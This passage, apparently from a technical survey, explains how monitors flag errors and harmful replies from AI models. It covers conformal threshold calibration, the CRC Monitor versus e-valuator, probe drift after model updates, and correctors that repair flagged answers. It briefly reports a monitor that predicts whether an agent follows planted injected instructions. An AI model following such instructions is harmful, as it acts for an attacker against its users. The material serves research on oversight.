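If a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.05.

This rule requires a calibrated score, and the harm of a missed tumour is hard to quantify. Developers therefore often set a limit on one kind of mistake and make the other as rare as that limit allows. A hospital might decide that its monitor may miss at most 10% of a classifier's errors, then choose the highest threshold that meets this limit.

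### The conformal correction

The hospital needs labelled errors that were not used to train the monitor. Suppose it has ten, and sets the threshold just below their second-lowest score so that the monitor misses only one. The measured miss rate is 10%, but on average the monitor will miss about 18% of new errors.

If a new error comes from the same source as the ten, its score is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses it if its score is the lowest or second-lowest, which has a probability of 2/11. The measured rate is too low because the hospital raised the threshold as far as these particular ten scores allowed.

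The same argument works for any sample. If the monitor misses $k$ of $n$ errors and the threshold lies just below the next score, the probability of missing a new error is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} = \frac{n}{n+1}\cdot\frac{k}{n} + \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Conformal risk control sets the alarm at the highest threshold that keeps this corrected rate within the limit. With 200 errors and a limit of 10%, the monitor can miss at most 19 of them, since 20/201 is just under 10%. Missing 20 would give 21/201, or about 10.4%.

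| Labelled errors | Misses at a measured rate of 10% | Average miss rate on new errors | Misses allowed after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 18.2% | 0 |
| 50 | 5 | 11.8% | 4 |
| 200 | 20 | 10.4% | 19 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10.1% | 99 |

With fewer than nine errors, even a threshold that catches them all fails the test, so the system would have to flag everything. The guarantee holds even for a poor monitor, but only because the system then flags most of the correct answers too.

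The derivation depends on the new error being equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This property is called exchangeability, and in practice it means that future errors must resemble the calibration errors. If the hospital collected its 200 errors on one scanner and then buys another, the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee is also weaker than it looks if the 200 errors come from only 20 patients, because errors on scans of the same patient are likely to be similar.

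### Average and high-probability guarantees

The 10% limit holds on average over all the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn. With samples of 200 errors, the true miss rate typically differs from the average by about two percentage points, and it exceeds 10% for almost half of the samples.

A stricter method keeps the true miss rate within the limit for, say, 95% of calibration samples. The monitor can then miss at most 12 of the 200 errors, so the threshold must be lower, which causes more false alarms.

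Keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5% with 95% confidence also takes more data than doing so only on average. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates the minimum. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among $m$ correct answers. The true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% only if all $m$ scores fall outside the top 5% of scores for correct answers, which has a probability of $0.95^m$. This drops below 5% at $m = 59$. A guarantee that holds only on average needs 19 correct answers.

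### The CRC Monitor

A language model's answer can go wrong at any step, so a monitor may check it many times. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, applied the conformal correction to this setting. Their CRC Monitor (for conformal risk control) receives a score $s_t$ after each step from a separate verifier model. The score is the estimated probability that the answer is correct or harmless, so low values are suspicious. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where

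$$s_t < \lambda,$$

and the system can then stop the answer or pass it to a person. The threshold $\lambda$ is the same for all steps.

A correct solution counts as a false alarm if any of its steps scores below $\lambda$, so only the lowest score in each solution matters. Calibrating single steps would not be enough. Gao calculates that if every step of a correct solution had an independent 5% chance of an alarm, a ten-step solution would have a 40% chance of at least one. *E-valuator* (2025) also states that calibrating a verifier's scores does not by itself control false alarms.

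*E-valuator* introduced the more complex method that Schirmer and colleagues used for comparison. It considers the whole history of scores and estimates how much more likely that history is for a wrong answer than for a correct one:

$$M_t = \frac{p(s_1,\dots,s_t \mid \text{wrong})}{p(s_1,\dots,s_t \mid \text{correct})}.$$

For a false-alarm limit $\alpha$, the monitor raises an alarm when the ratio $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a limit of 5%. The limit would hold for any number of steps if the ratio were exact, but in practice a classifier for each step has to estimate it. A second version sets the threshold from additional correct answers instead of using $1/\alpha$.

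Schirmer and colleagues tested the methods on solutions to the MATH problems by Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% right, and Mistral-7B, which got 26%. The verifier was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the process reward model that Ni and colleagues compared with ReProbe. They also tested detection of harmful replies in two data sets, FineHarm and Anthropic Red Teaming. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article about the study, gives these approximate results for a false-alarm limit of 20%.

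| Data | Caught, CRC Monitor | Caught, e-valuator | Share of the text before the alarm, CRC Monitor | Share of the text before the alarm, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

On mathematics, the single threshold catches about as many errors as the sequential method, and sooner. The Red Teaming delays are harder to compare because they cover only the conversations that each method caught, and the CRC Monitor may have caught mainly those that turned harmful early.

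The CRC Monitor's false-alarm rate stayed within its limits on average. The $1/\alpha$ version of e-valuator exceeded its 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions, perhaps because its ratio is only an estimate.

The quality of the score mattered more than the choice between these methods. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with Mistral's own token probabilities, which require almost no extra computation, the share of wrong solutions caught at a 30% limit dropped from over 90% to about 50%.

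Schirmer and colleagues also calibrated the monitor to limit missed errors, which e-valuator cannot do. The miss rates stayed within their limits, but strict limits caused many false alarms, especially on Claude's solutions. They link this to Claude's larger share of correct solutions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the false-alarm rate is the fraction of correct solutions that are flagged, which doesn't directly depend on how many there are. Claude's errors may be harder for the verifier to tell from correct work.

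### High AUROC, poor alarms

A monitor with a high AUROC may still catch few errors at a low false-alarm rate, since AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no one would use. Gao tested this with monitors that combined a language model's activations with features of the text. The monitors predicted whether a request was high-stakes, whether the model would refuse, whether an agent (a model that uses software tools) would follow a planted instruction, and whether an agent would fail a web browser task. Gao set the thresholds with 95% confidence on separate data.

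| Target | AUROC | Caught, 5% limit | Caught, 10% limit | Actual false-alarm rate, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 0.96 | 64% | 74% | 2% |
| Refusal | 0.93 | 72% | 78% | 9% |
| Planted instruction | 0.80 | 3% | 58% | 20% |
| Failed browser task | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The browser tasks had only 23 independent calibration cases without a failure, too few for either limit. In the planted-instruction test, the agent tried each case ten times, and an alarm on any harmless attempt counted as a false alarm. Another monitor in this test had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction.

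The 20% false-alarm rate is unlikely to be due to chance. For a monitor that read only activations, the rate was 18.7%, or 14 of 75 cases. Gao calculated that the probability of at least 14 false alarms would be about 0.002 if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. The two sets contained different user tasks, a mild change compared with what a deployed agent may encounter.

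In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained the monitor specifically for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. Developers who know roughly what false-alarm rate they can accept should compare monitors at that rate.

### Lost calibration and lost ranking

When a threshold stops working, the monitor may still rank errors above correct answers, or it may have lost that ability too.

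| What has changed | Ranking | Effect on the alarms | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the error rate | Same | Recall and false-alarm rate hold, but precision changes | Rescale the probabilities |
| All scores have moved up or down | Same | Recall and false-alarm rate change | Set a new threshold on new labelled answers |
| Errors and correct answers get more similar scores | Worse | No threshold restores the old performance | Retrain, realign or replace the monitor |

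If only the error rate changes, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the conformal limit on misses still holds, because it depends only on the scores of errors. A threshold based on costs needs correcting, since every answer is now more or less likely to be wrong. The correction multiplies the odds of an error:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

If the error rate rises from 5% to 20%, an answer with a score of 0.30 now has a 67% probability of being wrong.

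New kinds of input can change the scores as well as the error rate. Suppose a new camera slightly blurs every image and raises all alarm scores by 0.1. The AUROC stays the same, and raising the threshold by 0.1 corrects for the shift. But if the blur hides details that the monitor relied on, some errors will score no higher than correct answers, and the monitor needs retraining or a different input.

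To find out which has happened, developers can label a random sample of recent answers and measure the AUROC. The sample must include answers that raised no alarm, or it will contain no missed errors. Labelling can take a lot of work, because at an error rate of 5%, developers need to label about 4,000 answers to find 200 errors.

For language models under changed conditions, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) recommends checking on the new data whether any threshold can meet the target, then using a method that adjusts the threshold as labels arrive. With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.01, such a method would lower its working limit on the miss rate by 0.9 percentage points after each missed error and raise it by 0.1 points after each caught error. These changes balance when the monitor misses one error in ten.

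### After a base-model update

Fine-tuning a base model can degrade its probes, as described earlier. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* also tested quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory.

Quantization was mostly harmless. The probes' AUROC dropped by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests, and no probe fell below an AUROC of 0.70. After fine-tuning with adapters, AUROC dropped by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests, and about 14% of probes fell below 0.70. Combining a quantized model with an adapter did the most damage.

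Recall at a strict threshold can also fall sharply when AUROC drops only slightly. For probes that detect high-stakes requests, the median AUROC over all updates fell by only 0.014, but the median recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 0.12.

In a follow-up test, realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 damaged probes without labels, retraining or recalibration.

Error probes may be harder to repair than the probes in this study, which detected properties of the prompt that are the same whichever model reads it. An updated model makes different errors, so some of an error probe's training labels become wrong. Realignment cannot correct those labels, so developers should test an error monitor on the new model's own answers, even after quantization.

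### Transfer to other inputs and models

A monitor that worked on new inputs and new models without retraining would avoid much of this labelling. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, tested how well separate networks predict different kinds of errors. Each "mentor" looks at an image and predicts whether a frozen classifier, the "mentee", will get it wrong. It also learns to imitate the mentee's class probabilities. Its loss is

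$$L = \alpha L_{\text{error}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{imitate}}, \qquad \alpha = (n/N)^q,$$

where $n$ is the current epoch, $N$ is the total number of epochs and $q$ sets how fast $\alpha$ grows. The mentor therefore starts by learning how the mentee behaves and shifts gradually to predicting its errors.

Han and Zhang trained mentors on three kinds of images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet: ordinary test images; out-of-domain images with added noise, blur, spatter or stronger colours; and adversarial images, which have tiny changes calculated to mislead the mentee. They tested each mentor on all three kinds. Mentors trained on adversarial images had the best average accuracy. Transformer mentors did better than convolutional ones, and a mentor trained on one mentee could also predict another's errors.

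Part of the advantage of adversarial images may be that they can provide many more errors to train on. One mentee classified 97% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, which leaves a mentor with only about 210 errors among its 7,000 ordinary training images. The out-of-domain images were mildly distorted pictures of familiar classes, so the results don't show that a mentor would recognize errors on entirely new kinds of objects.

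For language models, Ghasemabadi and Niu used a Gnosis monitor trained on Qwen3 1.7B to judge answers from larger models in the same family, without further training. The table compares its AUROC with that of a Gnosis monitor trained on each larger model.

| Answers by | Data | Monitor from the 1.7B model | Model's own monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B-Thinking | Mathematics | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 4B-Thinking | TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.89 |
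| Qwen3 4B-Thinking | MMLU-Pro | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 8B | MMLU-Pro | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The transfer worked less well between models that write in different styles, such as one that reasons at length and one that answers directly.

Larger Qwen3 models have more activations per token than the 1.7B model, so the 1.7B model's monitor, Gnosis, can't read their activations directly. Ghasemabadi and Niu describe the monitor as a reward model for the 1.7B model's siblings, which suggests that the 1.7B model processes the larger model's text and Gnosis reads the resulting activations. If so, the result shows that a small separate network can evaluate a larger related model's output, but not that the two models represent errors in the same way.

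Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested shared representation more directly. They ran a fixed set of 300 example questions, called anchors, through every model. To describe a new question, they measured the angle between its activations $u$ and each anchor's activations $v_j$ in the same model:

$$r_j = \arccos\frac{u\cdot v_j}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}.$$

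This gives 300 numbers for a model of any size, so a probe trained on one model can be applied to another. Applying it to a new model requires no labels from that model, only one pass over the anchors.

The probes were trained to predict from the model's activations which option in a question is correct. Comparing that prediction with the model's answer would give an error detector. The AUROCs below are for questions with two options.

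| Data | Same model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| MMLU | 0.962 | 0.959 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.891 | 0.725 |

On TruthfulQA, the probe lost over 40% of its advantage over chance. Models may differ more in which misconceptions they have learned than in how they represent school science. Averaged over all tasks, which included predicting whether a mathematics solution would be correct, transferred probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over chance. Bakker and Louizos also report successful transfer to related data sets.

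Orgad and colleagues had less success when they moved ordinary correctness probes to new data sets. Gnosis had a lower AUROC on MMLU-Pro than on mathematics and trivia, but its calibration error on MMLU-Pro stayed between 0.05 and 0.11 for the four models in the main comparison.

A probe transferred to a new model may rank that model's outputs by likelihood of error without using any labels from it, but setting an alarm threshold with a conformal guarantee still requires labelled errors from the new model.

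### Monitors that record activation ranges

Some monitors need no error labels at all. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) recorded the range of activations that a classifier produces when it is right, and treated anything outside that range as suspicious. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the training images through the finished classifier and keep the activations of one late layer for every correctly classified image.
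2. Within each class, group similar activations into clusters.
3. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every activation. These limits form a box.
4. For a new image, raise an alarm if its activations lie outside every box of the predicted class.

In a small example with two activations, the box for one class runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first activation and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. The monitor accepts an image with activations of 0.03 and 0.35 but raises an alarm for one with 0.03 and 0.45, because the second value is above 0.39. The check is fast and leaves the base model unchanged.

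The monitor never raises an alarm on an image used to build the boxes, but it can raise one on ordinary new images. With $m$ stored images, the chance that a new image from the same source sets a new minimum or maximum for a given activation is at most $2/(m+1)$. With 5,000 images in a class and 512 activations, the chance that this happens for at least one activation could reach about 20%. Henzinger and colleagues suggest enlarging the boxes if such false alarms are common.

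The network can still misclassify an image whose activations fall inside a box. The boxes were designed to detect objects from unknown classes, and the monitor will accept a cat as a dog if the cat produces typical dog activations. Other detectors of unfamiliar inputs share this weakness, so these monitors are best combined with one trained on errors.

Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, replaced the yes-or-no check with a distance. For a cluster with centre $c$ and a box that extends $r_i$ from the centre along activation $i$, the distance of a new point $p$ is

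$$d = \max_i \frac{|p_i - c_i|}{r_i}.$$

In the example, if the centre lies in the middle of the box, the rejected image has a distance of 2. Each class has its own threshold, which starts at 1, the edge of the box.

Whenever the monitor raises an alarm, a person provides the correct label. If fewer than 90% of the alarms are justified, the system adjusts the monitor, for instance by raising a threshold. Once the system has enough examples of a new class, it trains a copy of the classifier to recognize that class and builds a new monitor from the copy. The original classifier keeps running unchanged, so the design meets the independence constraint as long as the copy never replaces it.

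This procedure adapts to new inputs as they arrive, but it can make the monitor miss more errors without anyone noticing. People label only the answers that raised an alarm, so the system can measure precision but not recall. Raising a threshold removes some false alarms but may also let errors through, and nobody labels those errors. Labelling a small random sample of the accepted answers would reveal some of them.

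## From flagging errors to correcting them

The table lists what a system can do with an answer that the monitor has flagged, ordered from the smallest change to the output to the largest.

| Response | What the user receives | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | No answer | The system withholds correct answers too |
| Hand over | An answer from a person or a stronger model | The second answer costs time or money and may also be wrong |
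| Sample again | Another answer from the base model | The base model may repeat its error |
| Replace the answer | An answer from a separate corrector | The corrector may spoil a correct answer |
| Change activations during the run | An answer the base model would not have given on its own | The change may disturb a computation that was going well |

All five leave the base model's weights fixed. The first four also keep its original answer available for comparison. The fifth, changing the activations, breaks the requirement that the base model's answers stay the same, and developers have to run the model a second time to find out what it would have answered without the change.

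### When correction pays

Abstention reduces coverage but never turns a right answer into a wrong one. The other responses can.

Suppose the base model has an error rate $e$, and the monitor has recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$. A corrector then repairs a flagged error with probability $c$ and spoils a flagged correct answer with probability $d$. Flagged errors make up a share $er$ of all answers, so repairs raise accuracy by $erc$. Flagged correct answers make up $(1-e)f$, so spoiled answers lower it by $(1-e)fd$. The total change is

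$$\Delta = erc - (1-e)fd.$$

In the earlier example with 10,000 answers, $e = 0.05$, $r = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$, so the monitor flags 400 errors and 950 correct answers.

| Repair probability $c$ | Spoiling probability $d$ | Repaired | Spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 200 | 95 | +1.05 points |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 120 | 190 | −0.70 points |
| 1 | 1 | 400 | 950 | −5.50 points |

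In the last row, the base model answers only yes or no, and the corrector reverses every flagged answer. This fixes every flagged error but also makes every flagged correct answer wrong.

Dividing by the share of flagged answers gives a simpler condition. With $p$ for the monitor's precision, correction pays when

$$pc > (1-p)d.$$

At this example's precision of 30%, $c$ has to be about 2.4 times as large as $d$. Without a monitor, the corrector would process every answer and $p$ would equal the 5% error rate, so $c$ would have to be 19 times as large as $d$. The more accurate the base model is, the more a corrector needs a monitor to keep it from changing correct answers.

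The formula treats $c$ and $d$ as fixed, but they depend on which answers the monitor flags. The errors that are easiest to detect may not be the easiest to repair, so developers should measure both probabilities at the threshold they intend to use.

### Handing over and sampling again

If the system sends flagged questions to a stronger model, $c$ is that model's accuracy on the flagged questions that the base model got wrong, and $d$ is its error rate on those that the base model got right.

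Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, counted how often replacing a language model's answer corrected a wrong answer and how often it spoiled a correct one. They tested three models on 150 competition mathematics questions. The starting answer was the most frequent one among 16 responses. They then collected eight more responses and replaced the starting answer only if at least $k$ of the eight agreed on a different one. This agreement rule took the place of a trained monitor.

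Additional responses from the same model rarely changed the answer, and at $k = 7$ or 8 they never did. Programs that the base model wrote to solve the question did better. At $k = 5$ they corrected 2.81 answers per 100 and changed 0.67 from right to wrong, and at $k = 6$ they corrected 2.59 and changed none from right to wrong.

A more accurate model repaired up to 9 answers per 100, but Ma and Zhang found no clear advantage in combining the two models over using the more accurate one alone. For the weakest base model, the combination scored lower at every value of $k$ than a vote among the stronger model's eight responses. Handing flagged questions to the stronger model therefore makes most sense when that model is too expensive to run on every question. In the 10,000-answer example, the monitor would send it only 1,350. Ma and Zhang ran the stronger model on every question, so they did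 not test this saving.

A system can also pass part of a problem to another model. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), when a correctness probe gives a low score, the system sends a question to a teacher model, and the base model then continues its own solution using the reply.

Sampling again doesn't require a second model, but it works only if the base model sometimes gets the question right. In Ma and Zhang's test, when the majority answer was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases.

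Even if a correct answer is available, the monitor has to identify it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) sampled 32 answers per question from Qwen3-14B and selected the one a probe rated most likely to be correct.

| Questions | At least one of 32 answers is right | Probe's choice is right | Majority vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 87.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| EntityQ | 44.7% | 31.5% | 30.6% |
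| NQ-open | 69.5% | 45.8% | 49.2% |

The probe did about as well as a majority vote, which requires no training. If the probe mainly recognized hard questions, it would have given all 32 answers similar scores.

Probes can also save computation by stopping a model's reasoning early when its answer already looks right. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) used a probe this way and significantly reduced the number of tokens.

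### Linear correctors

The mathematicians Alexander Gorban and Ivan Tyukin, with colleagues, studied correctors for finished AI systems long before probes on language models became common. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (2018) explains that correctors are useful because retraining a whole system can introduce new errors and may cost too much.

A corrector of this kind can read the system's inputs, internal signals and outputs. As *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (2021) explains, it learns from a collection of cases in which the system worked normally and a set of labelled errors. The simplest version is a Fisher discriminant,

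$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{right}}),$$

where $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$ and $\mu_{\text{right}}$ are the average signals in the two groups and $\Sigma$ describes how the signals vary within a group. This formula gives the weights directly, without repeated training steps. If $w^\top h$ exceeds a threshold, the corrector changes the system's response.

The surprising claim is that one linear function can usually separate an error from thousands of correct answers. The reason is geometric. Suppose the activations are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. Draw a line from the centre to the error, and place a flat boundary across it at a distance $\rho$ from the centre, with the error on the far side. The share of the ball beyond the boundary is at most

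$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\rho^2)^{n/2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, this limit is about 12% in 10 dimensions but less than one in three million in 100 dimensions. Out of 10,000 correct answers, the boundary would cut off at most about 1,200 in 10 dimensions and probably none in 100 dimensions. The error is almost certain to lie more than 0.5 from the center, because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is near its surface.

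*Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2017) proves results of this type for evenly filled balls and some other distributions, even when the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension. *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016) reports experiments in which single-neuron correctors fixed more than ten independent mistakes without damaging the system's existing skills. *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) proposes adding further correctors on top of the first as new errors appear.

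The early theorems assume that the data points are independent random draws that spread out in many dimensions. Data from a layer with 4,000 activations may not spread out this way, because many of the activations rise and fall together.

The same geometry also limits correctors. In the evenly filled ball, a new, unrelated error has the same tiny probability of falling beyond the boundary as a correct answer. The corrector would therefore fix the error it was built for and miss almost all others. It can catch new errors only if they resemble known ones. "High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning" extends the theory to data with many small clusters. A modern error probe uses the same kind of linear function, but developers usually train it on many errors and test it on new ones.

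### Memories that override a frozen model

A memory of corrections also starts from known errors, but it stores what the system should have answered.

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) introduced SERAC in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*. SERAC stores each correction as text, such as a question with its new answer. A scope classifier estimates the probability $g(z_i,x)$ that a new input $x$ concerns the stored correction $z_i$. If the highest probability is below one half, the base model answers as usual. Otherwise, a separate small model takes the best-matching correction and the input and generates the answer. The developers train the scope classifier and the small model on example corrections, and this training does not involve the base model's weights.

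SERAC performed well on question answering, fact checking and dialogue, while earlier model-editing methods each performed poorly on at least one of these tasks. Its scope classifier recognizes only questions related to errors that someone has already reported, so it is not an error monitor in the usual sense. The repair probability can be high for those questions, but false matches can accumulate as the memory grows. If each stored correction had a 0.0001 probability of wrongly matching an unrelated question, and these mistakes were independent, 1,000 corrections would wrongly match about 9.5% of unrelated questions.

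GRACE, which Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2023) presented in *Aging with GRACE*, stores corrections as activations. Each entry has a key $k_i$, which is the activation that a known error produced at one layer, a radius $\epsilon_i$, and a replacement value $v_i$. For a new input with activation $h$, the layer's output becomes

$$h' = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if the nearest key } k_i \text{ lies within } \epsilon_i \text{ of } h,\\ \text{the layer's usual output} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

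Gradient descent finds the value $v_i$ that leads to the correct answer. The gradient passes back through the later layers but updates only $v_i$. If a new error falls within an existing entry's radius and has the same correct answer, GRACE enlarges the radius. If the correct answer is different, GRACE shrinks the radius and adds a new entry.

Hartvigsen and colleagues used GRACE to make thousands of corrections in sequence to T5, BERT and GPT models, with little effect on unrelated inputs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) later found in *WISE* that GRACE reliably kept its corrections but seldom applied them to reworded questions. A reworded question can produce an activation outside the stored radius, and a larger radius would cover more unrelated questions. SERAC's scope classifier has the same trade-off between recall and false alarms.

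### Networks that rewrite answers

A network that rewrites answers can also correct errors that nobody has pointed out. In *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained a corrector to improve a base model's answers without changing the model. They sampled several answers to each input, scored them, and paired worse answers with better ones. For mathematics problems, the better answer was a program that gave the right result. The corrector learned to write the better answer when given the input and the worse one. Its own attempts then supplied more training pairs, and it could revise an answer several times.

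The corrector improved the base model's results on mathematics, writing sentences with required words, and avoiding toxic text, even when it was much smaller than the base model. A corrector can be small because it starts from a draft instead of producing the whole answer itself.

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to helpfulness and harmlessness. Its corrector first learned to copy answers unchanged, then to turn answers into versions corrected by people or stronger models. Learning to copy first is a way to keep the spoiling probability low, which matters because the corrector processes every answer, with no monitor to select the ones that need correcting. One corrector improved the answers of eleven language models on average. However, the training data recorded preferences, so the results don't measure how many factual errors such a network would repair.

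Later work raised doubts about correction without outside information. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) cites an analysis that attributed part of the gains from some self-correction methods to oracle labels, which gave the system the correct answer while it was deciding what to fix. An oracle reduces the false-alarm rate to zero, so a corrector tested this way cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

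### Hidden error awareness

The signal that detects an error might also help to repair it. Yuan and colleagues tested this with the linear probes described earlier, which read a model's activations at the end of a mathematics solution. In cross-validation on three larger Qwen2.5 models, the probes' AUROC was 0.76 for the model with 14 billion weights, 0.96 for the one with 32 billion and 0.98 for the one with 72 billion. A probe trained on mathematics did not work well outside it, with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55 on commonsense questions.

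The model's stated confidence was much less informative. On a scale from 1 to 5, it averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. In one wrong solution, Qwen2.5-3B calculated a farm's weekly milk production by multiplying the daily amount by 30 instead of 7. It rated its confidence at 5, while the probe gave a 93% probability of an error. For 65% of the wrong solutions, the stated confidence was at least 4 and the probe's score was above one half.

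Yuan and colleagues then tried four ways to turn this signal into better answers, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights.

#### Steering

Activation steering adds a fixed direction to a model's activations while it writes, or removes one. Yuan and colleagues took the probe's weight vector, scaled it to length 1 to get $\hat w$, and subtracted that component from the activations:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w.$$

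With $\alpha = 1$ the component disappears, and with $\alpha = 2$ it changes sign. On the 3B model, accuracy was 53% without steering, between 55% and 56% for values of $\alpha$ up to 5, and 47% at $\alpha = 8$. On the 7B model, accuracy was 60% without steering and at most 64% with it. With 200 test problems, each figure would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so most of these changes could be due to chance.

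#### Choosing among several solutions

The second method sampled up to 12 solutions and kept the one with the lowest alarm score. These are the accuracies with 12 solutions:

| Base model | Random choice | Lowest alarm score | Majority vote | At least one is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56% | 62% | 75% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 70% | 75% | 91% |

Correct solutions were usually available, but selecting with the probe was little better than selecting at random. This is consistent with the earlier comparison of solutions to the same problem, in which the 3B model's probe had an estimated AUROC of only about 0.65.

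#### Asking the model to revise

In the third method, the model reviewed its solution and gave a new answer. Revising every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points on both models. Revising only the wrong ones, which requires an oracle, raised it by 1 point.

The accuracy formula gives the repair and spoiling probabilities behind these figures. The 3B model began with an error rate of 40%. With the oracle, $r = 1$ and $f = 0$, so $0.4c = 0.01$ and the repair probability $c$ is 2.5%. When the model revised everything, $0.01 - 0.6d = -0.03$, so the spoiling probability $d$ is about 6.7%. Revision would raise accuracy only if the monitor's precision were above about 73%, and even a perfect monitor could raise it by only one percentage point. These estimates rest on small differences in accuracy, but they show that better detection would not have helped much here.

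#### Patching

In the last experiment, Yuan and colleagues took activations from a correct solution and put them into a new run on the same problem. They either replaced the activations completely or blended the two sets:

$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{wrong}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{correct}}.$$

For comparison, they also subtracted the error direction on the same problems.

| Change to the activations | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B |
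|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replaced completely | 35% | 33% |
| Blended, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 52% | 20% |
| Blended, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0% | 7% |
| Error direction subtracted, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 65% | 47% |
| Error direction subtracted, $\alpha = 2$ | 61% | 47% |

An even blend destroyed the output. Subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which fits poorly with the paper's statement that all four interventions failed. But the gain is probably only two problems out of 15, since every figure in the 7B column is a multiple of one fifteenth.

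#### Diagnostic or causal?

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal. They compare the probe to a thermometer, which can measure a fever but not cure it. They suggest that a solution's quality comes from computations spread over many layers and that the probe reads a summary of them, so changing the summary doesn't change the computations.

Only two of the four experiments, steering and patching, test this directly by changing the activations. The failure of choosing among solutions shows that the probe ranks solutions to the same problem poorly, and the failure of asking for revisions shows that the model rarely corrects its mistakes. The steering results are within the noise. Patching inserted activations from one text into another, which may have disrupted the model so much that any useful effect was lost.

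In other settings, patching can carry a solution from one run to another. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) moved single activations from a model's written reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. On average, 17% of these activations recovered the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Directions that predict and directions that steer

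The best direction for detecting errors may be a poor one for steering. Suppose one activation is $a_1 = s + z$ and another is $a_2 = z$, where $s$ tends to be higher before an error and $z$ is unrelated noise. The best probe computes $a_1 - a_2 = s$, so its direction is $(1,-1)$. On average, however, errors differ from correct answers only in $a_1$, so the difference between the group means points along $(1,0)$. Steering along the probe's direction also changes $a_2$, which may serve some other purpose in the network.

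Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between these two in three language models. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

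Yuan and colleagues steered along the probe's weights, so a different direction might have worked better. Three other studies suggest that the choice of direction isn't the whole explanation.

*Detection Without Correction* tested the mean difference at six strengths on all seven of its models. No strength corrected any of the models' wrong answers to trivia questions. However, the intervention changed only one layer at one position, so a broader one might have corrected some.

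*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tried seven methods of correcting errors, including small adapters trained to make the correct answer more likely. None consistently improved success on new questions, although the tests were small.

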